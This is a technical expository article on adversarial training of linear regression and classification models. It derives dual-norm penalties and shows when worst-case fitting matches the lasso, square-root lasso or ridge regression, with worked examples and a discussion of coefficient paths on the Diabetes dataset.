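# Adversarial training and dual-norm regularization in linear models

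## Linear models, perturbations and dual norms

Adversarial training trains a model to predict well even after small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs. It became prominent with neural networks, where such changes can be too slight for a person to notice. The MIT lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) show a photograph of a pig that a network classifies as an airliner after a little noise is added. The worst such change is hard to find for a neural network, so training methods only approximate it, but for a linear model a short formula gives it exactly. The formula also connects adversarial training to the older statistical practice of penalizing large weights. The penalty measures the weights with the dual of the norm used to measure the input changes.

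### Linear regression and linear classification

A linear model takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers (the features), multiplies each feature by a weight, and adds up the results together with a constant b, the intercept:

w·x + b = w_1 x_1 + … + w_d x_d + b

In linear regression, this output predicts a number y, such as a patient's blood pressure. The residual r = y − (w·x + b) is the prediction error. Least squares, the standard method, picks the weights and intercept that minimize the average of r² over the n training examples.

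In linear classification, the label y is +1 or −1, and the prediction is the sign of the output w·x + b. The margin, m = y(w·x + b), is positive when the prediction is correct and grows as the output moves further to the correct side of zero. The usual training losses for classifiers, such as the logistic and hinge losses, never increase as the margin grows.

With many features and few examples, least squares tends to fit the noise in the data, often with very large weights. A common remedy is to add a penalty on the weights. The lasso minimizes

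(1/n) Σ r_i² + λ‖w‖₁

and ridge regression minimizes

(1/n) Σ r_i² + λ‖w‖₂²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The double bars stand for norms, which are measures of the size of a vector. For any p ≥ 1 the Lp norm is

‖w‖_p = (|w_1|^p + … + |w_d|^p)^(1/p)

The three most important Lp norms are L1, the sum of the absolute values of the entries; L2, the Euclidean length; and L-infinity, the largest absolute value, which is the limit as p grows. The vector w = (3, −4, 0) has L1 norm 7, L2 norm 5 and L-infinity norm 4. The lasso penalizes the L1 norm and tends to set many weights to exactly zero, while ridge regression penalizes the squared L2 norm, which shrinks the weights but rarely makes any of them exactly zero.

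### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Least squares takes the training inputs as they stand. Adversarial training lets each input x_i move by a perturbation Δ_i of size at most ε, takes the perturbation that makes the loss on that example largest, and then looks for the weights and intercept that make the average of these worst losses smallest:

minimize over w and b: (1/n) Σ [ maximum over ‖Δ_i‖_p ≤ ε of loss(y_i, w·(x_i + Δ_i) + b) ]

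Mądry and colleagues separate adversarial training into an outer minimization over the model and an inner maximization over the perturbations. The worst perturbation depends on the weights, so it changes as they change. Each example has its own budget ε, so moving one input by the full amount doesn't reduce how far the others can move. Data augmentation, which trains on randomly altered copies of the data, averages the loss over the alterations, whereas adversarial training takes the maximum.

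The number ε is the perturbation radius, and p determines the norm used to measure a perturbation's size. Under the L-infinity norm, every feature may change by up to ε simultaneously. Under the L2 norm, the input may move a Euclidean distance of up to ε in any direction. Under the L1 norm, the absolute changes may total at most ε, whether they are in one feature or several. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) describes L2 and L-infinity as the typical choices.

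From here on, perturbations change inputs but never labels, as in Feng and Paudice's setup, because a change small enough to be admissible should not alter the right answer. The intercept b is not penalized, because it multiplies no feature and so perturbing the features does not affect its contribution to the output. If software stores the intercept as the weight on an extra feature always equal to 1, b ends up in the norm with the other weights unless the programmer exempts that feature from perturbation. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, leave the intercept out of their models. Including it does not change the derivations below, since b only adds a constant to the output for any one example.

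### The dual norm

Replacing x by x + Δ changes the output of a linear model by exactly w·Δ, which does not depend on x. The inner maximization for every example therefore reduces to finding the largest value of w·Δ subject to ‖Δ‖_p ≤ ε.

The largest value of w·Δ over perturbations Δ of norm at most 1 is, by definition, the dual norm of w. For radius ε it is ε times the dual norm, because scaling Δ scales w·Δ by the same factor. The dual of the Lp norm is the Lq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so L1 and L-infinity are dual to each other and L2 is dual to itself.

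The proof has two halves. The upper bound is Hölder's inequality:

|w·Δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖Δ‖_p

Hölder's inequality is immediate when p is infinity, because the sum of the products |w_j||Δ_j| cannot exceed the largest |Δ_j| times the sum of the |w_j|. The case p = 1 is the same with the roles of w and Δ exchanged. For p strictly between 1 and infinity, we first rescale both vectors so that ‖w‖_q = 1 and ‖Δ‖_p = 1. We then apply Young's inequality, ab ≤ a^p/p + b^q/q for non-negative a and b, to each product |Δ_j||w_j|. Summing over the features gives at most 1/p + 1/q = 1, and undoing the rescaling gives the inequality for the original vectors. Since ‖Δ‖_p is at most ε, the output cannot change by more than ε‖w‖_q.

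The other half requires an example of a perturbation that reaches the bound. Meyer (2017) works through the three main cases in *Notes on Maximization of Inner Products over Norm Balls*.

- **L-infinity.** Each feature can move by ε independently of the rest, so each should move in the direction of its weight's sign. The perturbation is ε·sign(w), and it raises the output by ε‖w‖₁. A feature with zero weight may do anything.
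- **L2.** The perturbation should point along the weight vector: ε·w/‖w‖₂. It raises the output by ε‖w‖₂, and for nonzero w no other perturbation does as well.
- **L1.** A unit of budget spent on feature j buys |w_j| of output. The whole budget therefore goes on the feature with the largest |w_j|, in the direction of that weight's sign, and raises the output by ε‖w‖∞. If several features tie for largest, any of them will do.

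Reversing the sign of the perturbation lowers the output by the same amount. For p between 1 and infinity, *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) gives a perturbation whose j-th entry is proportional to sign(w_j)|w_j|^(q/p). At p = 2 the exponent is 1 and the perturbation is a multiple of w. As p grows, the exponent falls towards 0 and the entries with nonzero weight approach equal size, as in the L-infinity case. The paper's separate formula for L1 mistakenly selects the largest weight instead of the largest absolute weight. For w = (3, −4, 0), it would perturb only the first feature and move the output by 3ε, when 4ε is possible.

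That vector makes a convenient worked example. Take a regression model with weights (3, −4, 0) and no intercept, an input x = (1, 0.5, 2) and a target y = 2. The output is 3 − 2 = 1, the residual is 1 and the squared error is 1. Because the output is too low, the worst perturbation lowers it further. With ε = 0.1 the three norms give:

| Norm of the perturbation | Worst perturbed input | Change in output | Squared error |
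|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | (1, 0.5, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| L-infinity | (0.9, 0.6, 2) | −0.7 | 2.89 |
| L2 | (0.94, 0.58, 2) | −0.5 | 2.25 |
| L1 | (1, 0.6, 2) | −0.4 | 1.96 |

The changes are 0.1 times the dual norms of w, which are 7, 5 and 4. If the target were 0, the residual would be −1 and the perturbations would point the other way, but the squared errors would be the same.

With three features, the L1 and L2 norms of the weights are similar. In high dimension they can differ greatly, which is how Mądry and colleagues explain the vulnerability of linear models to tiny changes in every pixel of an image. Suppose a model has 10,000 features, each with weight 0.01. Its L2 norm is 1 and its L1 norm is 100. At ε = 0.1, an L2 perturbation can change the output by up to 0.1, and an L-infinity perturbation can change it by up to 10. Much of this difference comes from how the norms measure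 the perturbation's size. A vector with 10,000 entries of size 0.1 has an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 10, so a radius means little unless the norm is specified.

### The worst case under a convex loss

So far the argument concerns the output. Training minimizes a loss, and the perturbation that moves the output furthest need not be the one that raises the loss most. For convex losses it is. Theorem 4 of Ribeiro and colleagues covers any loss L that is a convex function of the output (it also asks for lower semicontinuity, which every finite convex function on the real line has). For every ε ≥ 0,

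maximum over ‖Δ‖_p ≤ ε of L(w·(x + Δ)) = the larger of L(w·x + ε‖w‖_q) and L(w·x − ε‖w‖_q)

Searching over all perturbations in d dimensions thus reduces to comparing two numbers. The theorem holds for any norm and its dual, not just the Lp family.

The published proof writes the convex loss as the upper envelope of a family of straight lines, finds the worst shift for each line, and reassembles the envelope. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, gives a shorter argument for L2 perturbations that also works for the other norms. As Δ ranges over the allowed set, w·Δ takes exactly the values from −ε‖w‖_q to +ε‖w‖_q. The extreme perturbations give the two ends, and scaling them down gives the values in between. The loss is then a convex function on an interval. Its graph lies on or below the straight line joining its endpoints, so its maximum is at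 an endpoint.

The two-endpoint formula can fail when the loss is not convex, as an application in the same 2023 paper shows. The appendix of Ribeiro and colleagues extends the theorem to principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, using the loss −(w·x)². This loss is concave in w·x and peaks at zero. If the perturbation is large enough to move w·x past zero, the worst case lies inside the interval, where the loss is 0, and the formula's value of −(|w·x| − ε‖w‖_q)² is too low. The formula is correct only while |w·x| is at least ε‖w‖_q. The regression and classification results do not depend on this application.

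In regression the loss grows with the absolute residual, so the worse of the two shifts is the one that pushes the output away from the target. It lengthens |r| by ε‖w‖_q. In classification the loss falls, or at least never rises, as the margin grows, so the worse shift is the one against the label, and it cuts the margin by ε‖w‖_q. Three forms of the worst-case loss follow:

- absolute error: |r| + ε‖w‖_q
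- squared error: (|r| + ε‖w‖_q)²
- a convex, non-increasing margin loss ℓ: ℓ(m − ε‖w‖_q)

If a linear classifier has weights (3, −4, 0) and a margin of 0.6 on an example, a worst-case perturbation of size ε = 0.1 reduces the margin to 0.2 under the L1 norm, 0.1 under L2 and −0.1 under L-infinity. Only the L-infinity perturbation makes the prediction wrong.

The derivation also shows that, for given weights, the worst-case perturbation is the same for every training example except for its sign, which depends on the sign of the residual or on the label. This is why the fast gradient sign method, a popular shortcut for neural networks, is exact for linear models. The method moves each input by ε times the sign of the loss's gradient with respect to that input. In a linear model that gradient is always a multiple of w, so wherever it is nonzero the perturbation is ε·sign(w) or its negative, which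 is the L-infinity optimum. In a neural network the gradient changes as the input moves, so the step is only an approximation.

Both problems are now convex minimizations over w and b, with no inner maximization. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) builds fast solvers from the margin form. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) obtains the squared form for kernel methods, which fit a linear model to a transformed, possibly infinite-dimensional version of the input. The perturbations there act on the transformed features.

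All three forms contain the dual norm of the weights, and it is tempting to read them as a loss plus a penalty. For absolute error that reading is correct as it stands. For squared error, expanding the square gives

r² + 2ε|r|‖w‖_q + ε²‖w‖_q²

and the middle term multiplies the norm by the residual. With the weights above and L2 perturbations of radius 0.1, an example that the model fits perfectly adds 0.25 to its squared error in the worst case. An example with a residual of 10 adds 10.25. Ridge regression would charge the same weights the same amount whatever the residuals, because its norm stands outside the squared error. In the margin form the norm sits inside the loss function, where its effect again depends on how well the model fits each example. The 2023 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues describes this as a departure from the traditional setting, in which the loss and the penalty are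 separate terms. Yet on a standard diabetes dataset the same paper finds that L-infinity adversarial training and the lasso trace out almost indistinguishable sets of weights. Under what conditions, then, does training on the worst case amount to adding a separate penalty?

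## Choosing the perturbation set: when worst-case fitting equals the lasso

Whether worst-case fitting equals the lasso depends on how the perturbation budget is divided among examples and features. Adversarial training gives each example its own budget. Earlier work on least squares with unreliable data divided the budget in other ways, and for some of these divisions the worst case is exactly a loss plus a penalty.

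Let X be the matrix of training inputs, with one row per example and one column per feature, and let r be the vector of the n residuals. Adding a perturbation matrix Δ to X changes r to r − Δw.

### One budget for the whole matrix, or one for each feature

El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, minimize the largest L2 norm that the residual vector can reach when the data contain an unknown but bounded error. They bound the error's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so a single budget ρ covers the whole matrix. If only the inputs contain errors, the worst case is

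maximum over ‖Δ‖_F ≤ ρ of ‖r − Δw‖₂ = ‖r‖₂ + ρ‖w‖₂

The left side cannot exceed the right, because Δw has length at most ρ‖w‖₂. Equality holds when Δ has the entry −ρu_i w_j/‖w‖₂ in row i and column j, where u is the unit vector in the direction of r. This perturbation lengthens the residual vector by ρ‖w‖₂ without changing its direction. El Ghaoui and Lebret also allow errors in the targets, which then act like an extra feature with its weight fixed at −1, so the penalty becomes ρ√(‖w‖₂² + 1). They interpret their method as Tikhonov regularization, the general name for ridge-type penalties, with the advantage that the size of the data error determines the penalty strength.

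Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, give each feature a separate budget. Column j of Δ, written δ_j, may have an L2 norm of up to c_j, whatever happens to the other columns. This suits features that come out of a noisy preprocessing step with errors of known size. The authors suggest choosing c_j so that the real error exceeds it only with some small probability. Their Theorem 1 gives the worst case:

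maximum over ‖δ_j‖₂ ≤ c_j of ‖r − Δw‖₂ = ‖r‖₂ + Σ c_j|w_j|

To prove this, we bound the length of the perturbed residual vector, r − Σ w_jδ_j. By the triangle inequality, it is at most ‖r‖₂ + Σ |w_j|‖δ_j‖₂, which is at most the right-hand side. Equality holds when δ_j = −c_j sign(w_j)u, with u as before (or any unit vector if r is zero). The perturbed residual vector is then r + (Σ c_j|w_j|)u, and the lengths of the two terms add because r is a nonnegative multiple of u.

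For example, suppose two training examples have residuals 1 and 7, and the weights are again (3, −4, 0). Every column has the budget c = 0.1√2, or about 0.141, which permits a root-mean-square change of 0.1 per entry. The worst perturbation lowers the first feature by 0.02 in the first example and 0.14 in the second, and raises the second feature by the same amounts. The residuals become 1.14 and 7.98, so the norm of the residual vector rises from 7.07 to 8.06. This increase of 0.99 is c times the L1 norm of the weights.

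Most of that perturbation went to the example with the larger residual. Adversarial training does not allow this, because it bounds each row of the matrix, whereas Xu and colleagues bound each column. With an L-infinity radius of 0.1, adversarial training would add 0.7 to each residual, making them 1.7 and 7.7.

When all the c_j equal c, dividing the objective by √n gives

√((1/n) Σ r_i²) + (c/√n)‖w‖₁

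This is the square-root lasso. The ordinary lasso uses the mean squared error instead of its root, but the two methods give the same set of solutions as their penalty strengths vary. A small change in the weights changes the mean squared error by twice the root-mean-square error times the change in the root. The weights that minimize the square-root lasso at strength κ therefore also minimize the lasso at strength λ equal to 2κ times their root-mean-square error, if that error is not zero. The conversion depends on how well the model fits, so the same c corresponds to different values of λ on different datasets. Using the same c for every feature also assumes that the features have comparable scales, so Xu and colleagues normalize the columns.

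The L2 and L1 penalties come from the same calculation. For fixed column budgets c_j, the worst case adds Σ c_j|w_j|. Maximizing this sum over the allowed budgets is the dual-norm calculation again, with budgets in place of perturbations. Limiting each c_j separately gives the L1 norm of the weights, limiting the root of the sum of the squared budgets (the Frobenius bound) gives the L2 norm, and limiting the sum of the budgets gives the L-infinity norm. Corollary 1 of Xu and colleagues extends the pattern to any symmetric norm on the budgets and its dual. Other constraints give less familiar penalties. For example, if at most k features can contain errors, each of size up to c, the penalty is c times the sum of the k largest absolute weights.

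### Matching the perturbations to the loss

Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, prove a more general version. Let g be the norm that measures the residual vector, and let h be any norm on the weights. Allow every matrix Δ for which g(Δv) ≤ λh(v) for all vectors v. Then

maximum over Δ of g(r − Δw) = g(r) + λh(w)

The proof again uses the triangle inequality and a perturbation that pushes r in its own direction. Any norm can therefore be an exact penalty, provided that the perturbation set limits the effect of Δ in the same norm as the loss. If g is the L2 norm and h is the L1 norm, the condition holds exactly when every column of Δ has an L2 norm of at most λ, which gives Xu and colleagues' set.

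If both norms are L2, the perturbation set contains every matrix that stretches no vector by more than a factor of λ. This set is larger than the Frobenius set with the same radius, yet it produces the same penalty. Because different sets can produce the same penalty, one cannot infer from a ridge-type penalty which errors its user had in mind.

Bertsimas and Copenhaver also cover row-wise perturbations, the kind used in adversarial training. For these, worst-case fitting is exactly equivalent to regularized fitting if the loss is the sum of the absolute residuals or the largest absolute residual. When the loss is the mean absolute residual, the penalty is ε‖w‖_q, which follows directly from the absolute-error formula for a single example.

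For the L2 norm of the residuals, equality generally fails and only bounds remain. If every entry of X can change by up to ε, which is L-infinity adversarial training, Theorem 4 of the paper places the worst-case norm between

‖r‖₂ + ε‖w‖₁ and ‖r‖₂ + √n ε‖w‖₁

For nonzero weights, the worst case reaches the upper bound only if all the residuals have the same absolute size. It approaches the lower bound when one residual is far larger than the rest. In the example with residuals 1 and 7, the bounds are 7.77 and 8.06 and the true value is 7.89. With 10,000 examples, the penalty strengths in the two bounds differ by a factor of 100, so the radius alone only loosely determines the strength of the corresponding penalty.

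The paper's conditions for an exact match are as follows, for at least two examples and residuals measured in the L_a norm:

| What the perturbation set bounds | Norm in the penalty | Exact when |
|---|---|---|
| The effect Δv, in the norm of the loss, by λh(v) | h | always |
| All entries of Δ together, in the Lp norm | Lq | a = p, or a is 1 or infinity |
| The singular values of Δ, in any Lp norm | L2 | a is 1, 2 or infinity |
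| Each row of Δ, in the Lp norm | Lq | a is 1 or infinity |

Bertsimas and Copenhaver count a match as exact only if the two objectives agree for every residual vector and every set of weights. This is stricter than a practitioner needs, because different objectives can produce the same solutions, as those of the lasso and the square-root lasso do. So even though exact equality fails for squared loss, the lasso and adversarial paths can be nearly identical, as Ribeiro and colleagues found on the diabetes data.

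### Why an L1 penalty sets weights to zero

The practical attraction of the lasso is that it drops features altogether. Lu (2026), in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, treats the optimality conditions for L1-penalized problems in general, but a single feature is enough to show the mechanism. Scale the feature so that its mean square is 1, and let ŵ be its least-squares weight. Up to a constant, the lasso objective is

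(w − ŵ)² + λ|w|

The penalty has a corner at zero, where its slope jumps from −λ to +λ. The squared term has slope −2ŵ at that point. If |2ŵ| is at most λ, moving away from zero in either direction costs at least as much in penalty as it saves in error, and the best weight is exactly zero. (In the language of convex analysis, zero is then a subgradient of the objective at w = 0.) Otherwise the minimum lies where the slopes cancel, at a distance λ/2 from ŵ on the side nearer zero. The two cases together make up the soft-thresholding rule:

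w = sign(ŵ) · max(|ŵ| − λ/2, 0)

With λ = 1, the lasso turns least-squares weights of 2, 0.4 and −0.7 into 1.5, 0 and −0.2. The ridge objective (w − ŵ)² + λw² has its minimum at ŵ/(1 + λ), so the same weights become 1, 0.2 and −0.35. The ridge penalty is flat at zero, so moving a weight slightly away from zero adds almost nothing to the penalty. The unsquared L2 norm has a corner only where all the weights are zero, so it can remove every feature at once but doesn't tend to remove them individually.

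Xu and colleagues instead explain the zero coefficients through perturbations. By their Theorem 5, some optimal solution uses only the features in a set I if an allowed perturbation of the other features makes them irrelevant, meaning that the robust regression still has a solution that uses only I when those features are fixed at their perturbed values.

The slope condition matches the robustness account. With column-wise budgets, the condition compares c_j with |x_j·u|, where x_j is the column for feature j and u is the unit vector along the residuals. This is the length of the component of x_j along the residual vector, and only that component can reduce the error to first order. If its length is at most c_j, an allowed perturbation can remove it completely, and the feature receives no weight. This argument fails with a single shared budget, because the worst perturbation under the Frobenius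 bound changes column j by only ρ|w_j|/‖w‖₂, so it barely affects a feature with a tiny weight.

Theorem 6 gives a corresponding condition on the data when all budgets equal c. If every feature outside I has a projection shorter than c onto the space spanned by the target vector and the features in I, then all the features outside I get zero weight. A unit of weight on such a feature cannot shorten the residual vector by as much as c, but it adds c to the penalty. The paper also allows projections of length exactly c, but its claim that every optimal solution then has these zeros is slightly too strong. For example, if the target is a unit vector and the only feature is c times that vector, every weight from 0 to 1/c is optimal.

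### Robustness, sparsity and stability

Xu and colleagues thus derive sparsity from robustness. They also use robustness to give a new proof that the lasso is consistent, meaning that its prediction error approaches that of the best linear model as the data grow. The lasso minimizes the worst-case error over a class of data distributions, including a smoothed version of the training data that converges to the true distribution if the perturbation budget shrinks slowly enough.

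Bertsimas and Copenhaver attribute the lasso's success mainly to its robustness rather than to sparsity, the usual explanation. The equivalence theorems only partly support this view. They hold for every dataset, including those with perfectly accurate features, and they provide a perturbation set for ridge-type penalties as well as the L1 penalty. Robustness in general therefore cannot explain why the lasso would do better than ridge regression on a given problem. Robustness to separate errors in each feature could explain this, but showing that it does would require evidence that the features contain such errors.

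The lasso also lacks uniform stability, which requires that removing any one training example change an algorithm's loss only slightly on every possible input. For ridge regression, the largest such change shrinks in proportion to 1/n, fast enough to yield strong guarantees on new data. Xu and colleagues prove in their Theorem 9 that for the lasso this change does not shrink as n grows.

Their proof duplicates every feature, so moving weight from one copy to the other changes neither the fit nor the L1 norm. It then adds one example whose target is 0, whose first copies are all 0 and whose second copies have values z. Putting all the weight on the first copies predicts this example perfectly. Without this example, putting all the weight w on the second copies is also optimal, and the prediction for the same input becomes z·w. They choose z and the data to make that error as large as possible.

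The construction relies on a tie, but the problem would remain if we broke the tie by scaling up the second copies very slightly. The lasso would then put its weight on the second copies, because they achieve the same fit with smaller weights, until the extra example made it switch back to the first. Ridge regression avoids this jump by dividing the weight between near-duplicates. The jump affects predictions only on inputs where the copies disagree, and predictions on ordinary data from the same source would hardly change. Still, a method can withstand errors in its features and be sensitive to the loss of one example, so anyone who claims that the lasso is robust has to specify the disturbance.

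### From the square-root lasso to adversarial training

The square-root lasso, which uses column-wise perturbations, and adversarial training, which uses row-wise ones, belong to one family. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, treat the training data as a probability distribution with mass 1/n on each example. They look for the distribution within a distance ε of this one that gives the model the largest expected squared error.

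The distance is the Wasserstein distance of order s, which measures the cost of moving probability mass to turn one distribution into the other. It averages the s-th power of the distance that the mass travels, takes the s-th root, and uses the cheapest way of moving the mass. Stefansson and colleagues measure travel by a norm on the inputs and forbid any change in the labels. For s from 2 to infinity, the worst-case error with the Lp norm is

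maximum over t of (1/n) Σ (|r_i| + t_i‖w‖_q)²

where the t_i are non-negative and satisfy ((1/n) Σ t_i^s)^(1/s) ≤ ε.

Each t_i is the perturbation radius for one example. The formula is the same as in adversarial training, except that the radii can differ between examples as long as their average of order s is at most ε. When s is infinite, that average is the largest t_i, so every example gets the full radius ε and the result is ordinary adversarial training.

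When s = 2, the triangle inequality gives the answer, as it did for column-wise perturbations. The root-mean-square of |r_i| + t_i‖w‖_q is at most the root-mean-square residual plus ε‖w‖_q, with equality when the t_i are proportional to the |r_i|. The worst-case error is therefore

(√((1/n) Σ r_i²) + ε‖w‖_q)²

Minimizing this is the same as minimizing the expression inside the brackets, which for L-infinity perturbations is the square-root lasso with penalty strength ε. Stefansson and colleagues credit this case to Blanchet, Kang and Murthy's *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (2016). For L2 perturbations, s = 2 gives the penalty of the Frobenius bound, with ρ = √n ε.

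When s < 2, the worst-case error is infinite for any nonzero weights, because a distribution can split an example and move a tiny part of its mass very far. The squared error grows with the square of the distance, while the constraint on movement counts only its s-th power. For example, with s = 1, ε = 0.1 and weights with a dual norm of 7, moving one millionth of the mass a distance of 100,000 keeps the average distance at 0.1 but raises the mean squared error by about 490,000. Moving less mass further would raise it more. When s ≥ 2, splitting an example doesn't increase the worst-case error, so the formula needs only one radius per example.

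Absolute loss has no such threshold. Its worst case is the mean absolute residual plus ε‖w‖_q for every s from 1 to infinity, because the loss grows in proportion to the distance an example moves, at the same rate for every example.

Under squared loss it does make a difference. For the two examples with residuals 1 and 7, weights (3, −4, 0) and L-infinity perturbations with ε = 0.1, the mean squared error before any perturbation is 25, and the worst cases are:

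| Order s | Radii for the two examples | Residuals after perturbation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (square-root lasso) | 0.020 and 0.140 | 1.14 and 7.98 | 32.49 |
| 4 | 0.066 and 0.116 | 1.46 and 7.81 | 31.58 |
| Infinity (adversarial training) | 0.100 and 0.100 | 1.70 and 7.70 | 31.09 |

If both residuals were 5, the unperturbed error would again be 25, but each example would have a radius of 0.1 under every order, and the worst-case error would always be 32.49. The objectives of adversarial training and the square-root lasso therefore differ only when the residuals differ in size.

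## Perturbing each example under squared loss: how close the result is to lasso and ridge

Averaging adversarial training's worst-case squared error, (|r_i| + ε‖w‖_q)², over the examples and expanding the square gives

(1/n) Σ r_i² + 2εA‖w‖_q + ε²‖w‖_q²

where A = (1/n) Σ |r_i| is the mean absolute residual. In the earlier example with residuals 1 and 7, where ε is 0.1 and the dual norm is 7, A is 4 and the worst-case error of 31.09 splits into 25 + 5.6 + 0.49. The square-root lasso has the same three terms, except that the root-mean-square residual, here 5, takes the place of A.

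### How the fit changes the penalty

The last two terms penalize large weights by an amount that varies with the fit, because A depends on the weights. If A were fixed, these terms would be an ordinary penalty on the size of the weights.

Each extra unit of L1 norm increases the lasso penalty by λ, whereas the adversarial training penalty grows at a rate of 2ε(A + ε‖w‖_q) per unit of dual norm. This rate is 0.94 in the example, but it would be 0.14 if the same weights fitted both data points perfectly.

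Adversarial training also rewards small absolute residuals as well as small squared ones, because lowering A shrinks the middle term. If ŵ is a solution of adversarial training, it also minimizes

(1/n) Σ r_i² + 2c · (1/n) Σ |r_i| + λ‖w‖_q

where c = ε‖ŵ‖_q and λ = 2ε(A + c), with A taken at ŵ and both numbers then held fixed. This follows because the two objectives are convex and have the same slopes at ŵ. For L-infinity perturbations, adversarial training is therefore a lasso with some absolute error mixed into its loss. We can't use this form to skip the original problem, since c and λ depend on the solution.

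For L2 perturbations the natural comparison is with ridge regression. In their 2025 paper on kernel methods, Ribeiro and colleagues rewrite the problem as a ridge regression that weights the examples unequally. If no residual is zero, example i has weight 1 + ε‖w‖₂/|r_i|, and the ridge penalty has strength

λ = ε² + εA/‖w‖₂

The examples the model already fits best receive the most weight. The penalty becomes stronger as the fit worsens or the model's coefficients shrink. The paper's formula for the optimal weights has its fractions upside down.

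### When the solution lies on the lasso path

As λ varies, the lasso solutions trace out a path, and each point on it has the lowest mean squared error of any weight vector with the same or smaller L1 norm. An adversarially trained model is on this path if, among weight vectors with the same L1 norm, a lower mean squared error always means a lower worst-case error. This condition can fail because the worst-case error also increases with the mean absolute error, A, and a weight vector may have a lower mean squared error than another but a higher A.

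The 2023 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues gives conditions under which A is constant. Suppose that the outputs are positive, every feature averages zero over the training data, and the model has no intercept. Suppose also that the weights are small enough to keep every prediction w·x_i below its target y_i. All residuals are then positive, so A is just the average residual. The predictions average zero, so A equals the average output ȳ, and the worst-case error is

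(1/n) Σ r_i² + 2εȳ‖w‖_q + ε²‖w‖_q²

Only the first term now depends on the fit. Comparing slopes again shows that the L-infinity solution ŵ is exactly the lasso solution with

λ = 2ε(ȳ + ε‖ŵ‖₁)

By the same reasoning, the L2 solution ŵ is the ridge solution with λ = ε² + εȳ/‖ŵ‖₂, provided ŵ is not zero. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that there is no closed formula for converting ε to λ. The expressions above can be evaluated only once ŵ is known.

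Their Proposition 4 states the condition on the weights as ‖ŵ‖_q ≤ min |y_i|/‖x_i‖_p, which by Hölder's inequality keeps each prediction no larger in magnitude than |y_i|. The inequality should be strict, because at equality a residual can be zero, where A has a corner and the claimed equivalence can fail. Even the strict condition is more demanding than necessary. The residuals only need to stay positive, but a single y_i near zero can force ‖ŵ‖_q to be near zero too.

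### Intercepts and centred outputs

The assumption about the intercept is the most restrictive one in practice. Most regression models have an intercept, and fitting it rules out the case in which all residuals are positive, because raising the intercept b slightly would shrink them all. Centring the outputs has a similar effect because the residuals then average zero, so unless they are all zero, some are positive and some negative.

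A dataset with three examples shows how much this matters. Its single feature takes the values −1, 0 and 1, and the outputs are 4, 5 and 6. Without an intercept, the residuals are 4 + w, 5 and 6 − w, so A is 5 for every w between −4 and 6. With ε = 0.1, adversarial training gives w ≈ 0.25, whereas least squares gives w = 1. If we subtract 5 from the outputs, they become −1, 0 and 1, and A is then (2/3)|1 − w|, which falls to zero as w approaches 1. Adversarial training with the same radius then gives w = 1, a perfect fit with no shrinkage. Fitting an intercept to the original outputs has the same result.

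In a model without an intercept, the strength of the penalty depends on where the output scale has its zero. For example, recording output temperatures in kelvin instead of degrees Celsius would shrink the weights more. Adding an intercept removes this dependence, but an exact match with the lasso is then no longer guaranteed.

An exact match is still possible when the residuals have mixed signs. Theorem 6 of Ribeiro and colleagues requires that no residual be zero at the solution and that

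Σ sign(r_i) x_i = 0

If the features are centred, this means each feature averages zero both over the examples the model underestimates and over those it overestimates. Real data would satisfy this exactly only by coincidence.

### The approximate match for symmetric features

Ribeiro and colleagues argue that the condition holds approximately in large samples if the features come from a distribution that is symmetric around zero. Flipping the sign of a symmetric random vector does not change its distribution, so the terms sign(r_i)x_i should average out to zero. Adversarial training would then have approximately the same solution as minimizing

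(1/n) Σ r_i² + (ε‖w‖_q + (1/n) Σ sign(r_i) y_i)²

with the signs fixed at their values for the solution.

This argument assumes that the signs of the residuals are independent of the features, which is not true in general. Suppose y = x and shrinkage has reduced the weight to 1/2. The residual is then x/2, which always has the same sign as x, so sign(r)x is |x|, and its average is well above zero. The argument works when the weights are close to the true ones and the residuals are mostly noise. It becomes less reliable as the radius grows, because the signal that the shrunken model misses stays in the residuals.

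For Gaussian data there is a better argument. Sabelli derives the expected worst-case error under L2 perturbations, which in the notation used here is

MSE + 2ε√(2/π) ‖w‖₂ √MSE + ε²‖w‖₂²

where MSE is the expected squared error. The factor √(2/π), about 0.8, is the ratio of the mean absolute value to the root-mean-square value for any Gaussian variable with mean zero. Because this ratio is the same for all weights, a lower mean squared error now always comes with a lower mean absolute error. For a given norm of the weights, the best-fitting model therefore also has the lowest worst-case error, which puts the solution on the ridge path. Replacing the L2 norm by the L1 norm gives the same result for L-infinity perturbations and the lasso.

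More generally, the paths should be close whenever the residuals keep roughly the same distribution, up to scale, as the weights change. They can differ more when a few residuals dominate or when the model begins to fit some examples exactly.

### Coefficient paths on the Diabetes data

The Diabetes dataset contains 442 patients and ten variables: age, sex, body mass index, average blood pressure and six blood serum measurements. The output measures how far the disease had progressed a year later. In *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022) computed the weights for ridge regression and for both kinds of adversarial training at 200 radii or penalty strengths, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. They used a standard algorithm for the lasso.

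Under L-infinity adversarial training, weights became zero much as they did under the lasso. The 2023 paper plots the weights against their L1 norm, and the plots for the two methods are nearly identical. This is the right way to compare the paths because it avoids the complicated conversion between ε and λ.

The paper also marks the part of the path where its theorem guarantees a match, which is where no prediction exceeds its target in absolute value. The two methods stayed extremely close outside that part too. However, the experiment suits the theorem, because the outputs are positive, the features are normalized, and the models have no intercept. The close match is therefore weaker evidence about models with an intercept, for which the main support is the Gaussian argument.

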